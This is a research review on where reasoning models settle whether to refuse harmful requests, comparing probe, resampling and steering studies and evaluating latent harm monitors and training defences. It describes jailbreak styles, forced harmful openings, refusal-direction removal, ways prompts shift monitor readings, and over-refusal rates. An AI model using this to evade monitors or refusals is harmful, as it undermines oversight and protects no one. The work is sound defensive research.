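Suppose the chain for the phishing request occupies positions 15 to 114, three fixed closing tokens occupy positions 115 to 117, and the answer begins at 118. The hidden states at "email" (position 9) and at the last template token (position 14) are the same for every chain. But the first word of the answer now depends directly on the state at position 117, where attention can also draw on the chain's 100 tokens. The outcome could be settled at the first token of the chain, at any sentence inside it,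 at the closing tokens, or in the answer.

### How much the chain determines

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much the outcome varies between chains of thought in four open-weight models. Three learned to reason by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Two of these, based on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the third, Qwen3-8B, imitates a larger Qwen model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, which included training to reason about a written safety policy in its chain of thought.

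The main dataset contained 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For this comparison, the researchers added 500 more borderline prompts because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the originals. They sampled five chains for each prompt and five answers for each chain, and graded every answer with StrongREJECT, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation among the five answers that shared a chain. If one chain always led to a score of 0 and another always to 1, the overall standard deviation would be 0.5 and the average within a chain would be 0.

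| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers that share a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The prompt's hidden states are identical in all 25 runs, so any consistent difference between chains must come from the chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, almost all of the variation disappeared once the chain was fixed.

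The smaller drops in the other three models are harder to interpret, because five scores tend to have a lower standard deviation than 25. If 10 per cent of a model's answers complied regardless of what the chain contained, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 over 25 answers but 0.19 over five, because most groups of five would contain no compliant answer. It would fall by about a third without any influence from the chain, and by more for rarer outcomes. Some of the halving in the distilled models could therefore be an artefact, but the 93 per cent drop in GPT-OSS-20B could not.

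Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a model could decide during the chain of thought and reach the same conclusion every time, so a low standard deviation across all answers doesn't show that the model decided beforehand, either.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

To find where in the chain the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes, but repeated answers from the same chain nearly always had the same outcome. This pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. If every answer were a coin flip, all five answers from a given chain would agree one time in 16, and this would happen for all five of a prompt's chains about once in a million prompts.

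They took 32 of these prompts for each of two models and split the chains into sentences. They had the model write the rest of the chain and the answer ten times from the prompt alone, ten times from the prompt plus the first sentence of the chain, ten times from the prompt plus the first two, and so on. In the distilled Llama model, the outcomes varied much less after the first few sentences, and often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation fell gradually over the whole chain.

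They then tested the opening sentences by themselves, with 15 completions for each. For one request about identity theft, five openings with similar meanings gave average scores of 0.00, 0.07, 0.18, 0.87 and 0.98. Openings that mentioned someone asking for this usually led to refusal, while near-paraphrases without that framing often led to compliance. But the opening sentence didn't always determine the outcome. The published results include 28 openings across six requests. Of these, 16 had an average score of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, while the other 12 fell in between, which left the outcome less certain.

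The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited these associations from DeepSeek-R1. They did not test a model with a different teacher, so the pattern could also be more general, since a sentence about what someone else is asking leads naturally to a discussion of that person's intentions.

It is also unclear why GPT-OSS-20B settles more slowly. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention its training and size as possible reasons. The prompts also differed, because they were selected based on each model's own behaviour. The published examples for the distilled model are mostly plainly harmful requests, while those for GPT-OSS-20B include a post arguing against surrogacy and a question about what might distress people at risk of suicide. A model may need longer to settle on an answer to a borderline request.

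### Prediction from the first thinking token

Ri and colleagues tested how well probes can predict whether a model will refuse before it writes any reasoning. They ran Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 2,885 benign prompts that tend to provoke refusals. They used a vote of four safety classifiers to label each final answer as a refusal or not, then used a logistic-regression probe to predict that label from the hidden state of the first thinking token.

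The main probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. A second probe, given only the identity of the first generated token, scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Predictions from the first answer token need this lookup baseline for comparison. It is weak here because reasoning models open nearly all their chains with the same few words. The main probe must therefore be using information from the prompt.

Ri and colleagues also fitted separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the input. Predictions were weak over most of the input and improved sharply near the end. Some of this improvement follows from the causal mask, because a token can't attend to later text, which may contain the part that reveals a disguised request's purpose. The researchers left out the template tokens, so the test can't show how much the template adds.

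### Why harmful prompts need a separate score

A probe that detects only harm can appear to predict refusal if the test mixes harmful and benign prompts. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 benign ones. A probe that identifies harm perfectly but detects nothing else would predict refusal with an AUROC of 0.85 over all 200 prompts. Among the harmful prompts alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives them all the same score. Only the second figure measures how well the probe predicts which harmful requests the model will refuse.

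*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports an AUROC for refusal in Qwen3-8B of 0.95 over all prompts but 0.87 among harmful ones.

Ri and colleagues' probes scored 0.90 to 0.97 with both pools combined, somewhat higher than the 0.84 to 0.95 within a single pool. Detecting harm explains little of even the combined score, because the prompts were hard enough that the models often answered harmful ones and refused benign ones. At the reported refusal rates, a perfect harm detector would score only about 0.55 to 0.65. The probes must have detected something closer to what the model was going to do.

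### Answers from a shortened chain

To see when the outcome stops varying, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains for each prompt and cut them to 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of their length, or left them whole. From each version they sampled eight final answers. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. One refusal in eight gives $4 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{7}{8} = 0.4375$.

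Ri and colleagues use 0.875 as the reference for a completely undecided model, because that is the measure's average over eight coin flips. The average is below 1 because eight flips split four–four only 27 per cent of the time. For $n$ flips, the expected value of $q(1-q)$ is $\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot \tfrac{n-1}{n}$, so eight flips give an average of $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} = 0.875$.

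The measured averages were below 0.2 with only 20 per cent of the chain, and fell further with longer portions. These values are far below 0.875, but a low average can still include a minority of chains whose outcome is undecided. An average of 0.2 would result if every shortened chain led to the less common outcome about 6 per cent of the time, or if 23 per cent of the chains were equally likely to end either way and the outcomes of the rest were fixed.

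The formula also can't detect a change that happens consistently. If a chain led to eight refusals when the model had to answer at the 20 per cent mark and eight compliant answers at the end, disagreement would be zero at both points even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome. Other comparisons suggest that such reversals are not typical. When Ri and colleagues turned thinking off, the more common outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the pool. Thinking made three of the models more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, but no model improved on both harmful and benign prompts.

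### Selected prompts and averages

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the chain of thought, while Ri and colleagues found that it rarely changes after the first fifth of the chain. Much of this difference comes from the choice of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled sentence by sentence only on prompts whose outcome varied from chain to chain, while Ri and colleagues averaged their disagreement measure over all prompts. If the outcome for 2 per cent of prompts were a coin flip until halfway through the chain, those prompts would add less than 0.02 to that average. The gradual settling in GPT-OSS-20B could therefore be real and still barely affect the results of Ri and colleagues. The distilled Llama model settles in the first few sentences, which usually fall within the first fifth of a chain, so its result fits both papers.

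The chain of thought may still affect whether the model refuses, even though the AUROC is high at the first thinking token, because an outcome can be predictable before it is settled. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. A probe that distinguishes the two halves perfectly has an AUROC of 0.90, in the middle of the range that Ri and colleagues report. But each prompt still gets its less common outcome in one run out of ten, and the chain may determine which run that is.

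### Changes of stance and safety reminders

A chain of thought may appear to weigh the request, for example by raising a safety concern and then setting it aside. To test whether such passages affect the final answer, Ri and colleagues had three large commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 per cent of chains contained at least one switch of stance. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from the chain before the switch and 100 from the chain after it.

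Between 71 and 92 per cent of the switches had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95 per cent of the answers already went the same way. The tests may have missed smaller effects, though. If half of the answers are refusals before a switch, a test with 100 answers on each side can detect only a change of about 14 percentage points or more. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so the reasoning can affect the answer, even if it rarely does.

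These results bear on defences that insert safety reminders into the chain of thought. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that such phrases strongly influence whether a reasoning model stays safe. Their method, SafeRemind, inserts one when the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly drops. Ri and colleagues tested a version with one fixed reminder. The gap in the table is the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for benign ones.

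| Model | Harmful refused, before → after (%) | Benign refused, before → after (%) | Gap, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 → 19.2 | 6.0 → 11.0 | 7.1 → 8.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4 → 67.5 | 21.2 → 44.9 | 8.2 → 22.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7 → 66.7 | 38.5 → 70.4 | 14.2 → −3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5 → 78.7 | 44.9 → 49.2 | 28.6 → 29.5 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that such defences make models refuse more without making them discriminate better. None of the nine defences they tested improved the refusal rates on both harmful and benign prompts in any of the four models. This standard is demanding because a model can get better at telling harmful from benign prompts while refusing more of both. The reminder seems to have had this effect in Olmo, where the gap between the two refusal rates nearly tripled. In Phi it had the opposite effect, and the model refused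 benign prompts more often than harmful ones. Even in Olmo, the reminder didn't produce more visible deliberation, since switches that significantly affected the answer fell by more than 60 per cent.

Defences based on further training also had mixed results. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safe chains of thought, cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9 to 30.9 per cent but raised its refusals of benign ones from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent. STAR-1, which uses a thousand reasoning examples from outside the model, raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance from 26.5 to 71.7 per cent. Training on outside chains also lowered the AUROC at the first thinking token by about 0.11, while training on a model's own chains left it unchanged. The early signal therefore depends on training and is not fixed by the prompt or the architecture.

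### A drop at the first generated token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the failure at the start of the chain of thought. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. They derived a refusal vector for each layer from attention heads that matter for safety in the chat models, then measured how far the hidden states of both kinds of model lay along these vectors. The measurements were similar while the models processed a harmful prompt, but at the first generated token they fell sharply in the reasoning models and stayed high in the chat models.

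They quantified this with the gap $G_t = S_t^{\text{chat}} - S_t^{\text{reasoning}}$, where $S_t$ is the average reading at token $t$. They took the change in the gap from the last prompt token to the first generated one and divided it by the average size of the four readings. For example, if the chat model stays at 4 while the reasoning model falls from 3 to 0, the gap grows by 3 and the average size is 2.75, which gives 109 per cent. The results were 189 per cent for Llama-8B, 100 per cent for Qwen-14B and 20 per cent for Qwen-7B, so the drop varies greatly even among models with the same teacher.

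A weakness of this comparison is that the chat model is starting a refusal at that token, while the reasoning model is starting its chain of thought, typically with "Okay" or "Alright". Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the distilled models begin this way even when they eventually refuse. The drop therefore also occurs in runs that end in refusal, so it can't by itself explain why other runs end in compliance.

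Interventions at that token nevertheless had large effects. Forcing the chain to begin with the word "Safety" cut the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 49 to 20 per cent in the distilled Qwen-7B and from 37 to 4 per cent in the distilled Llama-8B. Adding a refusal direction at the first token instead cut it to 15 and 7 per cent, respectively. Forcing a word changes the text that the model continues, as forced openings do in ordinary chat models, and this could explain the first result without a collapse. The second result is better evidence that the hidden state at this token matters.

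Yang, Yu and colleagues also trained an artificial token, SafeToken, which is added to the end of the prompt. It lowered the two rates to 4.8 and 2.2 per cent. When a token trained with the same data and settings was placed before the request, the rates were 64.9 and 41.9 per cent, higher than with no token. Position clearly matters for this method, although the settings may be less suitable for a token far from the chain of thought than for one next to it. SafeToken also raised over-refusal on XSTest, from 13.2 to 37.2 per cent in Qwen and from 5.2 to 11.6 per cent in Llama.

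### A drop at the end of the chain

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop at the other end of the chain. They trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the final token, then applied it to every token from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose gradually, reached a plateau about as high as in well-aligned models, and then fell abruptly at the fixed tokens that close the chain. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no cliff.

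They describe the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses, but the probe may have detected harm, or just the topic, instead of refusal. Its examples of refusal came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and its other examples came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. If the probe learned that difference, the plateau would mean that the model is reasoning about something harmful, which is true whether it goes on to refuse or comply.

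Single-token readings also vary widely within a chain. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes that predicted whether an answer would be harmful reached an average AUROC of 92.5 per cent using the highest score over the whole chain, but only 72.0 per cent using the score at its last token. A low reading at the closing tokens could therefore partly reflect the tokens themselves. This can't fully explain a cliff that appears only in poorly aligned models, though, because well-aligned models write closing tokens too.

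Yin and colleagues traced the drop to individual attention heads by passing each head's contribution at the closing tokens through the probe. A few heads strongly lowered the probe's score. Weakening 3 per cent of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10 per cent. They rescaled the output to keep the model from generating gibberish, which a safety classifier would count as harmless.

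This shows that the heads affect the outcome, but not that they do so at the closing tokens. The intervention scaled each head's output at every position, so it could also have changed the chain as the model wrote it. The same limitation applies to the test in which Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The cliff shrank and the model refused more often, possibly because the suppressing heads had less text to act on, or just because the shorter chain contained less text in favour of complying.

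Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the average hidden states of refused and answered runs lie, relative to the variation within each group. This separation was large at the start of the chain, small in the middle, and large again at the end. The increase at the end can be consistent with the cliff because the height of the score and the separation between outcomes are different quantities. If the score drops at the closing tokens only in runs that go on to comply, the average score falls and the separation grows.

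### Predictions from partial reasoning

An early warning from the chain of thought would be useful to a monitor, provided that the hidden states contain more information than the text. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested this in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, using s1.1, a family of reasoning models trained on a thousand science and mathematics examples, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All the prompts were harmful, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising harm.

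They took the hidden state at the end of each sentence, reduced it to 50 dimensions and trained a logistic-regression probe to predict whether the final answer would be safe. On the smallest s1.1 model, the probe's F1 score was between 69 and 74 on three benchmarks. The best text-based method scored 52 on two of them and 65 on the third. Seven graduate students who judged 60 sampled cases from the text also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the chain of thought.

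The probe's advantage over text was smaller in the distilled models. In the Llama version, the probe had a higher F1 (58 against 52), but a text classifier did better on a measure that covers all thresholds (61 against 54). Hidden states may be a better source than text in general, but the size of the advantage depends on the model and on how strictly a monitor has to avoid false alarms.

The probe also worked on incomplete chains. After 20 sentences, it could predict whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. This doesn't show that the model made its decision in those 20 sentences, since Ri and colleagues could already predict much of the outcome at the first thinking token. The later sentences may also have affected the answer, since the probe could still be right most of the time if they usually confirmed the model's first tendency.

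### Steering with the chain fixed, removed or rewritten

Probing can't separate the effects of the hidden states from those of the text, because the two develop together. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) varied them independently in the distilled Llama-8B model. They chose 100 harmful requests that the model refused, then steered it away from refusal while controlling the chain of thought.

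| Steering | Chain | Complied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | original | 0 |
| direction from the end of the instruction | original | 39 |
| direction from the end of the thinking | original | 43 |
| direction from the end of the instruction | removed | 70 |
| direction from the end of the instruction | rewritten under steering | 94 |
| none | rewritten under steering | 48 |

Steering the model with its original chain of thought in place reversed fewer than half of the refusals. The model had written that chain before refusing, and its answer could still draw on it. When the model rewrote the chain under steering, nearly all the refusals disappeared. About half of this effect remained after the steering ended, with the rewritten chain still in place, so the steering had worked partly through the text.

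With 100 requests, the differences between 39, 43 and 48 per cent could be due to chance, but 70 and 94 per cent are clearly higher than those figures and different from each other. The 70 per cent figure is the most doubtful, because a model trained to reason before every answer is in an unfamiliar situation without a chain. Only a run with neither steering nor a chain could show how much of the change comes from that unfamiliarity. Yang, Meier and colleagues take the 70 per cent result as evidence that the original chain actively restores refusal, which is plausible but needs that control.

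This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, who found that cutting the reasoning short increased refusals. The results differ because Yang, Meier and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so its chains supported refusal and removing them weakened refusal. Yin and colleagues studied models that often complied, so many of those models' chains supported compliance. In both studies, the answer partly followed the chain.

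The chain of thought also complicates removing a refusal direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing it increased harmful compliance in all four models they tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Performance on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent. In Sarvam-30B, a single intervention also had little lasting effect.

Refusals are also harder to score in reasoning models. Yang, Meier and colleagues checked two scoring methods against human labels on 50 answers. Matching stock refusal phrases detected 36 per cent of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84 per cent.

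### Where the studies place the failure

| Study | Where the signal or outcome changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | mostly readable at the end of the prompt, rarely open after a fifth of the chain | probes, answers from shortened chains |
| *First Token Matters* | first generated token | projection onto refusal vectors, interventions at that token |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | opening sentences in a distilled model, gradual in GPT-OSS-20B | resampling on selected prompts |
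| Chan and colleagues | readable in partial chains | probes at the ends of sentences |
| Yin and colleagues | closing tokens of the chain | probe scores, weakened attention heads |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | hidden states and chain text together | steering with different chains |

Differences between models can't be the main reason the studies disagree, because all six include the distilled Llama-8B. Its refusal signal apparently drops at the first generated token, recovers to a plateau and drops again at the closing tokens, although the two drops were measured with different instruments, one of which may measure harm rather than refusal. If the signal does recover, the first drop can't cause compliance by leaving the model without a refusal signal for the rest of the run. It more likely acts through the text, because a weak signal at the start makes certain opening sentences more probable,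 and for some prompts those sentences determine whether the model refuses.

The drop at the closing tokens would then often come too late to decide the outcome. On the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, the outcome was usually settled many sentences earlier, so the drop may be where the probe's score first reflects a result that the chain has already determined. This explanation is less convincing when the model complies after a chain that leans towards refusal. In an example from Chan and colleagues, s1.1 wrote in its chain that a request was illegal, then fulfilled it anyway.

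An experiment could separate the two accounts by keeping the text of such a chain fixed and weakening the suppressing heads only at the closing tokens. If refusals returned, those tokens would have their own causal effect. If refusals returned only when the heads were weakened throughout the chain, the closing tokens would only pass on what the model had already written.

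## Where monitors and defences can sit

A monitor needs hidden states that distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones early enough for the system to intervene, but these don't have to be where the model decides to refuse. A defence that changes the model is harder to build, because the states it changes must also affect the answer. In many runs where the model complies, harm can still be detected from the hidden states, so the evidence on refusal supports monitoring more directly than it supports changing the model.

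| Placement | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at the end of the instruction | harm in the request, before any answer exists | disguised requests, harm that first appears in the answer | almost no computation, but requires access to hidden states |
| Monitor at the template | harm and the tendency to refuse, given the whole prompt | attacks that weaken the signal there, harm that first appears in the answer | the same |
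| Monitor during the answer | harmful text as the model writes it, whatever the prompt looked like | the first harmful words, some disguised answers | repeated checks, each of which can raise a false alarm |
| Training that links recognition to refusal | whatever the model already recognises as harmful | harm the model doesn't recognise | a training run and possible over-refusal, but nothing extra per request |

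### Reading the request

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, classifies a request by the model's hidden state at the last instruction token. If the state indicates harm, the system can cut off the response. Otherwise, according to Zhao and colleagues, the model should answer, but a classifier alone can't make it do so. A model that wrongly refuses "Write a phishing quiz for new staff" would still need steering or a second attempt.

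Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsafe content. On harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75 per cent accurate and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8 per cent. The result is more impressive because Latent Guard reads the hidden states of Qwen2, the same model the prompts had got past. But all of these prompts were harmful, so accuracy here is the share detected and doesn't measure false alarms. The lead was also larger than is typical. Across jailbreak methods, Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better. Its other clear strength was on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

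Tampering with the answer can't affect a monitor that reads only the prompt's activations, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing them. The system can compute the monitor's result during the prompt pass and store it. A linear probe on an eight-billion-parameter model needs only a few thousand multiplications, while the model needs several billion to process a single token.

However, the user controls the prompt. Text before the request can change the states that the monitor reads, and text after it moves the reading to another token, such as "advance" if the user ends with "Thanks in advance". Taking the highest score over all the instruction tokens would help with this but cause more false alarms. It wouldn't help with a request whose meaning the model hasn't inferred by the end of the prompt, or with an innocuous request that leads to a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues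 found that probes fitted on one collection of prompts can fail badly on another.

### Reading the template as well

A monitor at the last template token can use the whole prompt, including anything after the request. Like a probe at the end of the bare request, it is safe from attacks that tamper with the answer. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, it also caught more of the plainly harmful requests than that probe did. It is weaker against roleplay, which shrinks the difference between harmful and benign requests much more at the template than at the request itself.

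The two positions are therefore more useful together than alone. *HARC* measured harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the template for three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompt | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| plainly harmful | high | high |
| benign | low | low |
| harmful, with a persona | high | low |
| harmful, reworded to sound acceptable | low | high |
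| harmful, wrapped in computer code | low | low |

A monitor that flags a high reading at either position would catch the persona and the rewording but miss the code, which looks benign at both. It would also flag some harmless requests. In the clustering experiment by Zhao and colleagues, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed little sign of harm at the instruction and a strong sign of refusal at the template, as a reworded attack does. These two readings alone might therefore not distinguish the phishing quiz from a well-disguised phishing request.

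### Harm that appears in the answer

Harm disguised in the prompt may still be detectable while the model writes its answer. *HARC* computed a second harm direction by averaging hidden states over the first 32 answer tokens and subtracting the average for benign answers from the average for harmful ones. Under the persona and rewording attacks, answers had about the same harm readings as other harmful answers, even though the reworded prompts had shown little sign of harm. Answers to the code-wrapped prompts had weaker readings but could still be distinguished from benign answers. The paper concludes that models recognise harmful content while writing it, even when they missed it in the prompt.

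"Recognise" may be too strong a word, because harmful and benign answers also differ in subject and vocabulary, and the direction could represent one of those differences instead of harmfulness. The comparison also used the answer token with the highest reading for each kind of attack, which favours high values. Refusal readings rose during the answer too, even though the model was complying, so a high refusal reading at these tokens is a poor predictor of what the model will do. These problems matter little for a monitor, which only has to separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

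Leong and colleagues found that probes trained on the template in certain layers could identify harmful content in the answer without retraining. Their defence runs such a probe as the model writes, and steers the hidden states to counteract the attack. They report that this significantly reduced attack success. Because the steering is tied to a probe, it should leave most harmless answers alone, whereas a constant push towards refusal would affect them too. The steering probably has to continue over many tokens, though. In the experiments by Kwon and by Kompella and Mahajan, this worked much better than steering a single token, which restored few refusals or had an effect that faded by the output.

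*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) builds a detector called SIREN from neurons that linear probes select in several layers. It outperformed open-source guard models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters, and it can check an answer as the model writes it. The parameter count leaves out the model that supplies the hidden states. Leaving it out is fair when that model is generating the answer anyway, but not when it has to be run just to screen text from elsewhere.

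### Reinserting the assistant header

The assistant header normally occurs once per answer, at the point where refusal is easiest to read. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts it again in the middle of the answer. The system does this in a temporary copy of the conversation so far, so the user's copy stays unchanged, and examines what happens at the added header.

In the first of two versions, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header. If these contain a refusal, the system shows it to the user and stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues. In the second, a linear probe classifies the hidden state at the inserted header, and the model writes nothing after it. The researchers trained the probe on about 30,000 conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens.

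The probe was more than 99.5 per cent accurate on held-out conversations, in models from several families. Probes on the last generated token did consistently worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, as the answer grew longer, harmful and benign answers became easier to separate at the inserted header and harder to separate at the last generated token. This may be partly because the header is always the same, while generated tokens differ from one reading to the next, so their states vary for reasons unrelated to harm. But using the same text each time can't fully explain the header's advantage, because inserting a newline, which is also fixed, worked less well than inserting tokens from the header.

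The main test forced the model to begin its response with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. In the table of results for Gemma-2-9B, the first two columns of figures show the share of harmful answers that the model or the monitor stopped, and the last two show the share of harmless prompts that the model refused or the monitor flagged.

| Defence | AdvBench (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | MMLU, harmless (%) | XSTest, harmless (%) |
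|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 14.0 |
| Training on refusals in mid-answer | 58.1 | 47.0 | 0.3 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 3.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 94.6 | 93.0 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
| Inserted header, short continuation | 90.8 | 79.2 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Inserted header, probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The 0.4 per cent on XSTest seems to include only the probe's own alarms. A monitor can stop an answer but not a refusal, so users would still see the 14 per cent of refusals that Gemma produces without it.

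The harmful openings all came from one deliberately misaligned GPT model, while the harmless answers were Gemma's own, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting unfamiliar writing rather than harm. This is less likely given a second test with jailbreak prompts, in which the model wrote the harmful answers itself. The probe reduced attack success on Gemma from over 50 per cent to 2 per cent. However, the researchers counted an attack as stopped even if the alarm came late, and they acknowledge that some harmful text may already have reached the user by then.

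The researchers interpret the results as evidence that the model already represents its answer as harmful and that the header brings this judgement out. The header could instead prompt a new assessment, since attention at the inserted tokens can draw on the whole answer so far. Gemma also judged its answers well when asked directly, and better than with the short continuation on all four harmful collections. So the judgement doesn't depend on the header, although the probe on the header is the most accurate way to obtain it. In models distilled from DeepSeek, the short continuation worked less well but the probe stayed near 100 per cent, so harm was again detectable even when the model didn't refuse.

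The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, roughly as long as generating one token. Checking every 25 tokens adds about 4 per cent to the generation time, and checking every 100 tokens adds about 1 per cent. Generating the continuation of up to 20 tokens could add up to 20 per cent when checking every 100 tokens. A separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes of memory to check an answer of 10,000 tokens, while the probe used 2 to 3 megabytes.

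The version without a probe needs no hidden states, so the researchers could also test it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. After a forced opening of 100 tokens, the model refused less than a quarter of the time, but with the inserted header it refused more than 95 per cent of the time, even after a forced opening of 500 tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off either kind of monitor.

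### Training the model to stop

Ordinary safety training gives the model little practice at refusing once a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues added training examples that each contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The harmful beginnings vary in length, which teaches the model to refuse at different points in an answer.

According to Lyu and colleagues, training has the strongest effect on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. "I cannot" is very unlikely after two sentences of instructions, so examples that place it there strongly train the missing switch from complying to refusing.

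*Any-Depth Alignment* reports that Gemma with this training stopped about half of the harmful answers after 500 tokens, compared with about 1 per cent without it. The training gave no protection against one attack that rewrites the prompt, which succeeded 94 per cent of the time with the training and 92 per cent without. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions cut the trained model's refusals after 100 harmful tokens from 90 to 10 per cent, while the header probe still caught more than 99 per cent of harmful answers after a thousand such steps. Qi and colleagues describe their method as an initial step that future attacks might defeat.

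Other forms of training reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested one that presents the training examples in planned stages. It measured how strongly safety training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer:

$$\delta_t = \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the unaligned model gives token $t$ after the request and the answer so far, and $q_t$ is the aligned model's probability for the same token.

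Between tokens 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with the staged method. A value of 3.3 means a token is about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model, and 9.0 means about 8,000 times less likely, so even the baseline had some effect well beyond the opening. The measure doesn't show what the model would write instead, and some of the suppression could apply only to the wording of that particular answer. But the staged method also made the models more resistant to forced openings, which a change of wording alone wouldn't explain.

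### Linking recognition to refusal

If a model registers harm without refusing, training could try to connect the two. *HARC* does this by fine-tuning the model so that harmful prompts produce high readings along both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between a template state and the refusal direction, and $m$ is the level that both should reach. With $m = 0.3$, a prompt that reads 0.4 for harm and −0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes only on refusal. Harmless prompts incur a loss when either reading is above zero. A matching loss applies to the first 32 answer tokens. Two further terms train the model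 to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless answers close to the original ones.

This formula raises the recognition and refusal readings separately, so it does not make refusal depend on recognition. The paper acknowledges that any coupling between them arises indirectly during training. The results were still good for three of the four attacks.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after (%) |
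|---|---|---|
| Attack success, rewording | 47.0 → 6.0 | 74.8 → 14.0 |
| Attack success, persuasion | 65.5 → 1.0 | 72.8 → 4.0 |
| Attack success, nested fiction | 24.5 → 1.0 | 63.7 → 1.0 |
| Attack success, code | 35.0 → 29.0 | 41.7 → 34.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.9 → 3.5 | 9.1 → 2.6 |
| Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | 7.4 → 8.1 | 9.4 → 4.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left average attack success at 15.7 per cent in Llama and 25.7 per cent in Qwen, compared with 9.2 and 13.3 per cent for the new method. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the models refuse far more harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves harmless answers.

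Versions of the defence trained at only the prompt or only the answer reduced attack success about as much overall as the version trained at both, though they differed in which attacks they handled best. Training at both places mainly lowered over-refusal. The results therefore don't show that a defence against these attacks has to cover both the prompt and the answer.

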